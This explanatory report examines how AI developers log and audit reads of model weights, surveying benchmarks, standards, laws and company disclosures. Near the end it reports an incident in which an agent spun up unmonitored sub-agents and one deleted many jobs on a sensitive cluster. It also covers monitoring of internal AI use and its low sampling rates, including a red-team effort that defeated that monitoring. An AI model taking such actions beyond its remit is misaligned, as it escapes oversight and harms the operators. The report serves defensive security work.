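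Fourteen of the 20 fine-tunes started from the finished Heron, so they are in the High tier. The other six started from checkpoints in the Standard tier. Four of those stay in Standard, but two move up to High because researchers trained them to answer every request.

Adapters need more judgement. Of the 200, 170 modify Heron and are useless without it. They start as High, but the developer can lower the 160 that only change things like tone or formatting. The other ten stay High because they remove refusals or add dangerous skills. The remaining 30 adapters modify a model that anyone can download. Most are harmless, but researchers trained three on dangerous biological data. Those three belong in the High tier because a thief could download the rest of the model for free and would only need to steal the adapter, which is a small file.

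| | High | Standard | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate checkpoints | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Fine-tunes | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Adapters | 13 | 160 | 27 |
| Total | 90 | 224 | 57 |

Only 90 of the 371 artifacts need individual approvals and close review. The developer can reduce that number by deleting unused checkpoints. Keeping only every sixth of the last 60 checkpoints, for example, removes 50 from the High tier. The developer also has to delete the backups of those 50 checkpoints and keep the records of who read them.

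### Parents, names and lower tiers

Inheritance works only if the developer records which model each file came from, because names don't reliably show this. *Coopshift* (2026) compares models before and after further training, which required identifying the parent of a fine-tuned version of InternLM2, an open model. The developer had published both "internlm2-base-7b" and "internlm2-7b". The fine-tuned version came from the first, but someone going by the names could easily have chosen the second, which had received additional pre-training.

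Hashes are more reliable because they identify the exact files. Researchers already use them this way in papers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the order in which each model's versions were trained and gives the hash of the exact snapshot downloaded. A developer can keep the same information in a table, with one row per artifact for its hash, parent, tier and owner. Grouping all versions under the released model's name would hide the ones without safeguards.

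RAND suggests that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until somebody has assessed them. An untested file should accordingly keep its parent's tier. The developer may lower it in three situations:

- It has published that exact model. Unpublished fine-tunes keep their tier until somebody tests them, since they may have dangerous abilities that the published version lacks.
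- Tests show that models anyone can download have caught up in the dangerous areas.
- The artifact is an adapter that adds nothing dangerous, and the developer stores it separately from the model it modifies.

Quantising a model or adding refusals does not justify lowering its tier. When a project ends, the team should delete the files it no longer needs instead of moving them to a lower tier. Somebody outside the project should approve each tier change and record the reason, because researchers have an incentive to lower tiers to reduce their paperwork.

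*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes an automated first check of every internal model, covering its abilities, its access to internal systems, what a thief could do with it, and how it differs from its base model. Running this check on 371 artifacts seems practical, while fully evaluating each one would not be. The check should be able to raise a model's tier as well as confirm it, since a fine-tuned model can be more dangerous than its base model.

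### Why alarms on volume miss small artifacts

Adapters make up more than half of the artifacts in the example but only about 0.2% of the data. The developer might follow RAND's advice to treat a tenth of a model as its useful size and set an alarm at 80 GB for Heron, but a person could then read 50 adapters without triggering it. Lowering the threshold to 1 GB would produce constant false alerts, because ordinary jobs read far more than 1 GB.

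Output limits also work less well for small files such as adapters. At 400 KB an hour, copying all of Heron off a protected server would take about 228 years, but copying one adapter would take less than six months. RAND warns that such limits may stop being useful if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities.

For small artifacts, reviewers need to look at which file somebody read, not how much data it contained. The High tier has only 13 adapters, so software can list every read of each one with the person, the job and the approval. It can also count how many different adapters a person reads. A researcher who normally uses three and reads 40 in a day should have an explanation, even though the total is only 64 GB. Automated comparisons of many adapters will cause some false alarms, but those comparisons should have a job on record.

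The software can also check whether the machine reading an adapter has loaded Heron, the larger model. A job normally loads an adapter to apply it to Heron, so a read by a machine that has never loaded Heron is unusual. The machine may have loaded Heron days earlier and kept it in memory, so the software should search the cluster's records back that far. This check doesn't work for adapters to a public model, because people can legitimately load that model almost anywhere. The developer should keep dangerous adapters of this kind in a separate bucket that only listed machines can read.

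### Copies held by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release, and may work with the versions that a developer should log most strictly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels of access that Jacob Charnock and other researchers had proposed. Its risk assessment for each level draws on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. The British defence think tank RUSI ran the project with support from Google.

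| Access | What the evaluator can do | Who should hold the read log |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and see the answers | The developer; the evaluator never reads the weights |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, or fine-tune the model | The developer, which should also log any new weights that the work creates |
| AL3 | Inspect the weights and all other internal parts | Whoever runs the machines, with a copy for the other party |

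The last column is a suggestion based on who can produce the records. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internal parts. They make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for logging and reviewing the sessions, and the developer alone responsible for making credentials expire automatically. They would also have contracts require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. They found no shared international standard for this kind of access, so each pair of organisations has to settle the details itself.

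The simplest arrangement is to leave the weights on the developer's machines and let evaluators work there. The developer then has a complete log, and the evaluator can check the entries about its own staff. But a detailed log could also show the developer which tests the evaluator ran, and the developer might adjust the model to pass them. The two sides should agree that the developer's security team will see who read which file, when, and how much data they read, while prompts and test code stay with the evaluator unless there is an investigation.

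If the evaluator holds a copy, the developer's log ends with the download, as Meta's did for LLaMA. The evaluator has to keep the log from then on and send each record promptly to the developer, so that neither side can change the history alone. The contract should name the people who may read the weights, the machines they may use and the deadline for deleting the weights. Both sides should review the reads, because the evaluator knows what its staff were working on and the developer has less reason to trust them.

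Recording individual names matters for research artifacts too. If a contractor's staff share an account, the log can't distinguish them from other people who obtained the password. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The essay doesn't say that anyone took the weights.

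### Academic groups and small safety organisations

Most academic work uses models that anyone can download, so universities don't need to log who reads them. A university group needs a log if a developer has lent it unpublished weights, or if it has made something dangerous from a public model. An adapter that gives a public model new hacking skills deserves more attention than the public weights on the same server, even though the adapter is much smaller.

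A small safety organisation may have no security staff at all. At SL1, RAND accepts a security team of one person. The following minimum adds a few inexpensive steps to the basic access log that SL1 requires:

1. Keep all unpublished weights in one storage bucket, with no copies on laptops.
2. Give each person their own account, and require a second factor to log in.
3. Turn on read logging, and send the records to a locked store in a separate account.
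4. Keep a table of the artifacts, with each one's hash, parent, tier, permitted readers and deletion date.
5. Once a month, have somebody who doesn't use the weights compare the reads with the team's work.
6. When a project ends, delete the weights, remove everyone's access and check that both steps worked.

If a team makes 200 full reads of an 800 GB model each month, Amazon would charge about $19 a month to log them. With the log entries grouped into one line per read, a reviewer can get through a month's reads in an hour or two. Setting this up might take an experienced engineer a day or two.

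A small team will probably have more trouble finding a reviewer than finding the money. In a team of six, everyone may use the weights, and the person who set up the log can probably also turn it off. Two organisations could hold the locked copies of each other's logs and review each other's reads, if their contracts with the developer allow it. The monthly check will rarely catch a theft in time to stop it, but the records will let the developer find out later what happened to its model. A team that can't do this should ask to work on the developer's machines instead of holding the weights itself.

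## What do security benchmarks, standards and laws ask for?

As of December 2026, no benchmark, standard or law discussed here legally obliges an AI developer to log every read of its model weights. RAND's benchmarks come closest, but they are voluntary. General security standards have detailed rules about audit records but let each organisation choose which events to record. The laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to describe how they protect weights, which a developer can do accurately without keeping a log of who read them.

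In the invented example from earlier, a researcher, Lee, submits an evaluation job that reads checkpoint X at 14:05 under the service identity cluster-reader. The benchmarks, standards and laws differ in how much of this they would require the developer to record.

### RAND's logging measures, level by level

Each of RAND's five security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Logging and monitoring it adds |
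|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | All sensitive interactions, stored in a "write-but-no-edit system" |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Manual review of a sample, automated anomaly detection, and a record of every authorised full copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Logs that hardware protects from editing, and an alert for any behaviour the developer can't identify |
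| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No further monitoring measure in RAND's overview |

At SL1, the record of Lee's job doesn't have to name Lee. The security team is expected to look at the logs after a breach, but not to review them regularly.

SL2 requires records of sensitive interactions, which RAND defines as direct access to the weights, to code that can access them, or to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. If an administrator turns off read logging for a bucket, that change should therefore leave a record too. RAND requires that people be able to review these records but doesn't require anyone to review them.

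RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer at SL2 may therefore have a good record of an employee's theft but no process that would lead anyone to read it. SL3 adds the sampled reviews and anomaly detection described earlier, and a wider insider threat programme. Employees with access to the weights are screened extensively every six months, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take place.

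At SL4, the logs go to a separate network through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. An administrator of the weights can send records through it but can't change them afterwards. Anomaly detection software must also match every communication to one of a small set of known uses, rather than just look for signs of trouble, and somebody investigates whatever doesn't match. This is practical only if the developer has already cut the number of ways to reach the weights. If thousands of research jobs read checkpoints directly, the list of known uses would be too long to help much.

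SL4 also includes a "time-buffered review", such as a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights can take effect. The wait gives several people time to notice and block a malicious change. It does not delay ordinary reads or the review of their logs.

RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They draw on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom RAND lists as insider-threat specialists. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The logging measures at the lower levels therefore have fairly broad support, but a developer that claims to have reached SL3 is applying a rough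 guide that another company could reasonably apply differently.

### Later work on SL5

RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The most detailed attempt to turn the level into requirements is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

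Under the draft, training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work that needs direct access to weights would take place in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Researchers could not type commands interactively inside an enclave. Two people would have to authorise operations on the weights, including at least one from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Lee could not run a new evaluation script on the weights until it had been tested and signed. But each read would come from a known program with a known purpose, so it would be much easier to explain.

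Yet the draft contains very little about logging. It adds requirements in ten families of NIST's security controls, but none in the audit family. It mentions logs only in passing, for example when it requires staff to record everything an escorted visitor does and calls for tamper-evident logs of the checks on AI chips' software. This is probably mainly because the first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, whereas a developer can turn on logging in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues say the complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, a set of US Defense Department requirements that incorporates the FedRAMP High controls discussed below.

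The draft also relies less on detection than RAND's lower levels do, because its limit on data leaving an enclave is meant to hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft. A missed alert would therefore do less damage, but investigators would still need logs to find out who had made the attempt.

The draft applies only to "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold the developer sets. A research checkpoint could fall outside the draft's scope if the developer sets the threshold too high or never tests the checkpoint.

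Other recent guidance doesn't fill the gap. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for model weights at the deployment stage, covering encryption, restricted access and storage on secure servers, but none is an access log. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh in importance, so they evidently still have to be developed. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that they could profit from its advice. However, the lack of an agreed audit protocol doesn't depend on their opinion.

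### The audit controls in NIST SP 800-53

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls written mainly for federal systems. Its audit family has 56 controls and enhancements. FedRAMP, the government programme that assesses cloud services used by federal agencies, reproduces them in *Audit and Accountability (AU)* and shows which ones apply to each class of service. Ten apply to Class B, 16 to Class C and 27 to Class D. Class D appears to match the older "High" baseline, which RAND includes in SL4.

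These are the controls that matter most for reads of weights:

| Control | What the organisation must do | Lowest class that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2 | Choose which events to log, and explain why they are enough for an investigation | B |
| AU-3 | Include six basic facts in each record | B |
| AU-6 | Review records at an interval it chooses | B |
| AU-9 | Protect records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | B |
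| AU-6(3) | Compare records held in different places | C |
| AU-9(4) | Restrict who can manage logging | C |
| AU-9(2), AU-9(3) | Store records on a separate system, and protect them with cryptography | D |
| AU-10 | Have irrefutable evidence of who performed chosen actions | D |
| AU-12(1) | Combine records into one trail with matching times | D |
| AU-9(1) | Write records to hardware that can't overwrite them | None |
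| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting records | None |

AU-2 is the most important of these and also the weakest, because it lets the organisation decide which events to log. Nothing in the catalogue specifically requires logging reads of a checkpoint. But the organisation has to explain why the events it chose would support an investigation after an incident. A developer that recorded logins and permission changes but not reads could not tell which models an employee had copied. An assessor should reject that developer's explanation, but whether they notice the problem depends on how well they know AI systems.

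AU-3 sets the content of a record. For Lee's job, a storage log could satisfy it like this:

| Required fact | Record of Lee's read |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Download of an object |
| When it happened | 14:05 |
| Where it happened | The bucket that holds checkpoint X |
| Source | Machine gpu-217 |
| Outcome | The request succeeded |
| Identity of the people, subjects or objects involved | cluster-reader, and the name of the weight file |

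The record satisfies the list, but it doesn't identify Lee or show how many bytes were delivered or who approved the job. An enhancement, AU-3(1), requires more fields from Class C upwards, but the organisation again chooses which ones. A developer can use AU-3(1) to make the job number, byte count and approval mandatory for every read of weights.

AU-10 deals more directly with the missing name by requiring evidence that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. That wording suits cluster jobs and AI agents. FedRAMP's minimum list of actions covers adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. A read is arguably a way of receiving data, but the list doesn't include reading, so a developer should add it explicitly to avoid a dispute during an investigation.

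FedRAMP's strictest class, Class D, doesn't include hardware write-once storage or two-person approval for deleting records. RAND's SL4 therefore goes further in protecting logs, although it includes FedRAMP High as one of its measures. A cloud provider's FedRAMP approval is even weaker evidence that a developer protects its logs, because the approval covers the provider's service and not the developer's own logging settings.

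### SP 800-171 and named people

SP 800-171 is a shorter NIST document for companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND includes its measures in SL3. According to Ancitus' *Audit & Accountability*, a page on an unofficial training site, SP 800-171 has nine audit requirements, including one to tie every action to a named person, without shared accounts. The same page warns that an assessor will want evidence that the company actually reviews its logs and responds to anomalies, not just proof that the logs exist.

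On that reading, a record of Lee's job that names only cluster-reader would not be enough, and a developer whose teams submit jobs through shared accounts would fail the requirement even with complete storage logs.

The document binds companies through government contracts and covers the government's information, which would not normally include weights that a company trained for its own products. A developer could meet every requirement on the servers that hold its government work and log nothing on its research cluster.

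### NIST's drafts for AI

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system by adding controls or filling in choices the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for model weights could fix the problem with AU-2 in one line by listing reads of weight files as events to log.

NIST published a concept paper for a series of AI overlays in August 2025. In January 2026 it released an outline of the first, for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). Developers of large language models are not the overlay's main audience. NIST (2026) assumes that the organisations using it already apply NIST's "moderate" set of controls. If that set resembles FedRAMP's Class C, as seems likely from the numbers, it leaves out separate storage, cryptographic protection and AU-10, so the overlay would have to add them.

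Two other NIST drafts address AI security, but neither creates a legal duty to log reads of weights. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) describes a nonbinding preliminary profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to organisations adopting AI. The second draft, SP 800-239, is more relevant to weights because it covers the data centres where developers train and run models. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the initial public draft analyses threats and security gaps and proposes basic recommendations.

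### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement doesn't mention access logs. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

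The Code's safety and security chapter is more specific about weights than the other legal texts. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. For unreleased weights, the listed measures include a "secure internal registry" of the devices and places that hold copies, and alerts when somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Only people and software that need access should have it, and the company has to review who and what has access at least every six months. The chapter also calls for background checks on people who could read the weights.

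In practice, the Code probably pushes developers towards logging reads, though it does not quite require them to and does not settle what a log must contain. A company would struggle to produce an alert about copying without some record of access, and a six-monthly check of permissions is much more useful alongside a log of who used them. But the registry only shows where copies are, not who opened them, and a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

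The chapter applies throughout a model's life, so it seems to cover unreleased checkpoints of a covered model as well as the finished one. It exempts models less capable than one anybody can download, an exemption that roughly matches the Basic tier in the earlier example of 371 artifacts. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, but it has no standing right to look through a developer's logs.

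### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum for these practices.

The description is still partly enforceable, because the developer must also follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to log every read and then keeps no log, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", there is little to enforce, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the text vague. The developer may also remove details from the published version to protect its security, so outsiders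 may not learn what it logs even when the framework is specific.

SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The EU Code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to report it.

Reporting duties also depend on the developer knowing about the theft. A company with poor logs will discover and report fewer thefts. Unless a separate rule requires logs, a less careful company can therefore appear to have had fewer thefts than a more careful one.

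New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties on weight security do not yet apply in December 2026. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it mainly requires developers to publish a framework describing their security practices and to follow it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit could matter more for logging than another published framework, because an auditor can ask to see the records behind a claim. For example, the auditor could pick ten reads from the storage log and ask the developer to name the person, job and approval for each. But an auditor who checks only whether a written policy exists would learn nothing about Lee's job. The effect on logging will depend on what auditors must test, and Gekker and colleagues' survey suggests the field has not yet agreed on that.

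The table sets these texts side by side.

| Text | Who is bound | What must be recorded | Artifacts covered | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's benchmarks | Nobody; voluntary | Account and time at SL1; all sensitive interactions from SL2 | All copies of weights that are critical to secure | Whoever the developer chooses |
| SL5 draft | Nobody; voluntary | No general log of reads so far | Models above the developer's own threshold | Whoever the developer chooses |
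| SP 800-53 | Federal systems, and cloud services through FedRAMP | Events the organisation chooses and justifies | Whatever is on the assessed system | Assessors and the agency |
| SP 800-171 | Contractors holding certain government information | Actions, traceable to a named person | Systems with that information; rarely a company's own weights | Assessors and the government customer |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | A registry of copies and alerts on copying; no explicit log of every read | Unreleased weights of the most capable models | The European Commission, on request |
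| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published description of security practices; no log of reads | Unreleased weights of frontier models | The Attorney General, through enforcement |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Mainly a published description; no log of reads | Frontier models | The state, through enforcement |
| Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers within its scope | Depends on what auditors test | Depends on the scope of the audit | Auditors |

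## What do AI developers say they log, and who checks?

The law leaves most decisions about logging to developers, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. None of the public statements discussed here promises a record of every read of every checkpoint, traceable to a named person. A company may still keep such records without describing them publicly.

### Anthropic's measures since May 2025

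In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The levels come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks. In its announcement, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

Two-party authorisation for access to weights is the control that matters most against insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended it in 2023. Under this approach, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems, and anyone who needs access must give a business reason and have a colleague approve it for a limited time. If the company keeps records of these approvals, they can become part of an audit trail.

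A longer report on the safeguards, also from May 2025, lists centralised logging of security events, automated analysis, alerts for suspicious activity, and decoys. In it, Anthropic calls monitoring access to weights "a key task" and says that two-party control and limits on outgoing data make it more manageable. That is plausible, since both reduce the number of reads and transfers that someone has to explain. But in its passage on monitoring, Anthropic doesn't specify which reads it logs, how long it keeps the records, or whether they cover research checkpoints. Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have audit logging and protections against insiders.

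In the most recent public list, from August 2026, Anthropic named ten controls on weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document. The controls include two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, restrictions on where cloud storage can be, and central monitoring for anomalies. Administrators with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. A reader therefore can't tell whether central monitoring covers all weight storage or has a known gap.

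### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against. The list includes "basic" insiders, whom a footnote defines as employees with no access to systems that process weights. It leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

This definition of a sophisticated thief depends entirely on access rather than skill. It classes a careless researcher who can request an hour with a checkpoint as sophisticated and an expert hacker in the sales department as basic. The standard therefore excludes nearly everyone whose name could appear in a log of authorised weight reads. Two-party control and monitoring still apply to these people, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the measures would stop them.

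Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, and promised in the announcement to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The exclusion remained in place in 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes the company's February Risk Report, which said that defending against such insiders takes security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

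Anthropic recommends more than it claims to have done. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the February 2026 version of the policy advises the whole industry to protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

The best-known criticism concerns people outside the company. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) points out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, and that Anthropic's models run in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of these companies ordered staff to extract the weights, they would have unlimited physical access to the machines, which makes the memory very difficult to protect. The host also controls the records of who enters the building, and Habryka doubts that Anthropic could confirm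 their accuracy. He concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exceptions. Holden Karnofsky thought the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope, because he counts partners' staff with access as insiders. He also doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka objected that counting partners' staff as insiders could expand the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky didn't think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights, but said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

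Habryka's reading of "insider" seems closer to how most people would understand a company's policy about its own employees. The theft seems unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The dispute still matters for logging, because a developer can't audit reads on a partner's machines without trustworthy records from the partner.

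### The goal of central records

Anthropic's most ambitious public plan for logging is in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals. As of the 19 October 2026 update, Anthropic describes one goal as "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state" for its internal AI development. The company aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

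The target date is 1 January 2027. In its October update, Anthropic said it had completed or retired several other goals, but it didn't report this one as complete. The wording and date are the same as in the May version, so the company hadn't weakened or postponed the goal between the two.

If Anthropic achieves this, it could have much of the audit trail described in earlier sections, with storage, scheduler and approval records in one place. That depends on which activities count as "critical", a term the summary of the goal doesn't define. Training a new flagship model surely qualifies, but a researcher's read of an old fine-tune might not, even though some research versions are as dangerous as the deployed model. The wording "moving toward" would also let the company declare success with partial coverage.

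Anthropic's October update changed other security goals, adding data-centre and computing-platform security to a broader list of improvements due by July 2027. The company also reported building prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, including work towards networks with no outside connection. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

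Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists three other candidate projects from February 2026 that would have helped more directly with insiders: software that learns normal behaviour and flags anomalies, continuous vetting for high-risk roles, and a trial in which even internal researchers would use models only through an interface. The last would make direct reads of weights rare, as RAND suggests. In April the company chose two different projects. It may be pursuing these three elsewhere, but it hasn't set public deadlines for them.

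### Gaps in monitoring internal AI use

The August Risk Report gives figures for a related kind of monitoring, in which AI models review how Anthropic's own staff and agents use AI. According to ai.rud.is, which relays the sampling rates, one monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent software. Another checks 25% of impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. After software removes false alarms, researchers examine about 50 cases a week by hand.

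At a 0.2% sampling rate, the monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reviewing a given harmful exchange and an 18% chance of reviewing at least one of 100 (1 − 0.998^100). "We monitor internal use" can therefore describe anything from complete coverage to one exchange in 500. These rates apply to AI conversations and don't show how Anthropic logs storage requests.

In one incident from the same report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. People discovered the problem because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm that. If an agent had copied a checkpoint instead, nothing would have disappeared to alert anyone. The company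 has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters.

### OpenAI and its employees' concerns

Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, as saying that safeguards must be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". That statement sets an aim but does not describe the records that would show whether OpenAI meets it.

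Some people who worked there doubted that the company took the aim seriously. In November 2026 Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, cited five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They had taken these to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The sources described three main problems:

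- OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work.
- Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and in Slack, a workplace chat service.
- Employees often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing models, and nobody regularly reviewed the tools' security.

OpenAI replied that the shared repository doesn't contain all its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now reviews internal tools regularly. A spokeswoman said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One source told Reuters that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

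The reply about weights is credible, since companies rarely store files of that size alongside code. But it rules out only one location for the weights, and doesn't establish how many people can read them elsewhere, whether OpenAI logs those reads, or whether the shared repository contains code that handles weights. RAND treats access to such code as sensitive in itself. The employees' complaints concern code, documents and tools, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI fails to log reads of checkpoints.

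Reuters also reported that in July researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. A log of that access would identify the account but not the person using it, as with Ding's badge at Google. OpenAI hasn't described the records behind its statement that it had "no indications" of Alfozan taking weights.

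### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

All four companies have published safety policies that deal with protecting weights. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists weight security among the elements they share. The comparison defines weight security as measures to prevent access by "unauthorized actors". An employee with permission to read a checkpoint is authorised, so a company could have strong weight security in this sense and still keep poor records of what its own staff read.

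Google DeepMind's policy also covers internal models to some extent. Delaney and colleagues cite its description of safeguards for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. That passage is about what a model might do inside the company, which is a separate issue from logging employees' reads of model weights.

METR's comparison shows that Meta, Microsoft and xAI have policies that address weight security, but not whether the companies log reads, monitor insiders or cover research checkpoints. Anthropic has described more of its measures and failures, but that alone doesn't justify ranking the other three below it on logging.

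### Who could check

A developer's internal audit team is probably best placed to check its logs, because it can see internal records and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the team's possible work into audits of models, of the systems around them (including logging), and of the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues think that ordinary security auditors could do most of a systems audit without scarce AI expertise, and that the results would stay valid longer than tests of a model, because logging changes more slowly than models do.

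Internal auditors' main weakness is that they work for the company. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor on the staff brings in outside specialists. A board could also require that auditors never report to the head of security, whose systems they examine.

Outside auditors certify some of these companies. By May 2025, Anthropic had several certifications, including two widely used security ones, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. It also said that outside auditors had made important suggestions about its first ASL-3 design. But a SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether controls that the company itself described worked over a period of months. If the company didn't list a log of weight reads among those controls, the auditor may not have looked for one. A customer or regulator should ask for the report's list of controls to see whether it includes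 such a log.

Regulators can demand evidence that a company would never publish. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers regularly tell regulators, in confidence, how many people can run a model, fine-tune it or read its weights, including the weights of retired but capable models. Developers would also report how they monitor internal access and whether they log every interaction. Regulators could then compare companies, but Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are useful only if someone in government can judge them.

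The newest proposal is to place evaluators from independent organisations inside the companies. Anthropic has committed to this and set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on how to fund them and protect their independence. An embedded evaluator could watch reviewers handle real alerts over several months, which an auditor on a two-week visit can't do. But the commitment is about AI risks in general, and evaluators could do this for weight logs only if they had the necessary access.

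A smaller exercise suggests that such access can reveal weaknesses missed by the staff who build and run a system. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

### What an auditor would ask for

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A written policy that requires logging is evidence of design. To test operation, the auditor has to check that the log records an event whose details the auditor already knows.

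The most direct way to check the logs is a test read. The auditor has someone read a dummy checkpoint, without telling the logging team when or from where, and then asks the team to find the read. The team should be able to produce the full audit trail for the read and report how long the record took to arrive. The auditor should also check a random sample of real records, because test reads reveal missing records but not false or unexplained ones.

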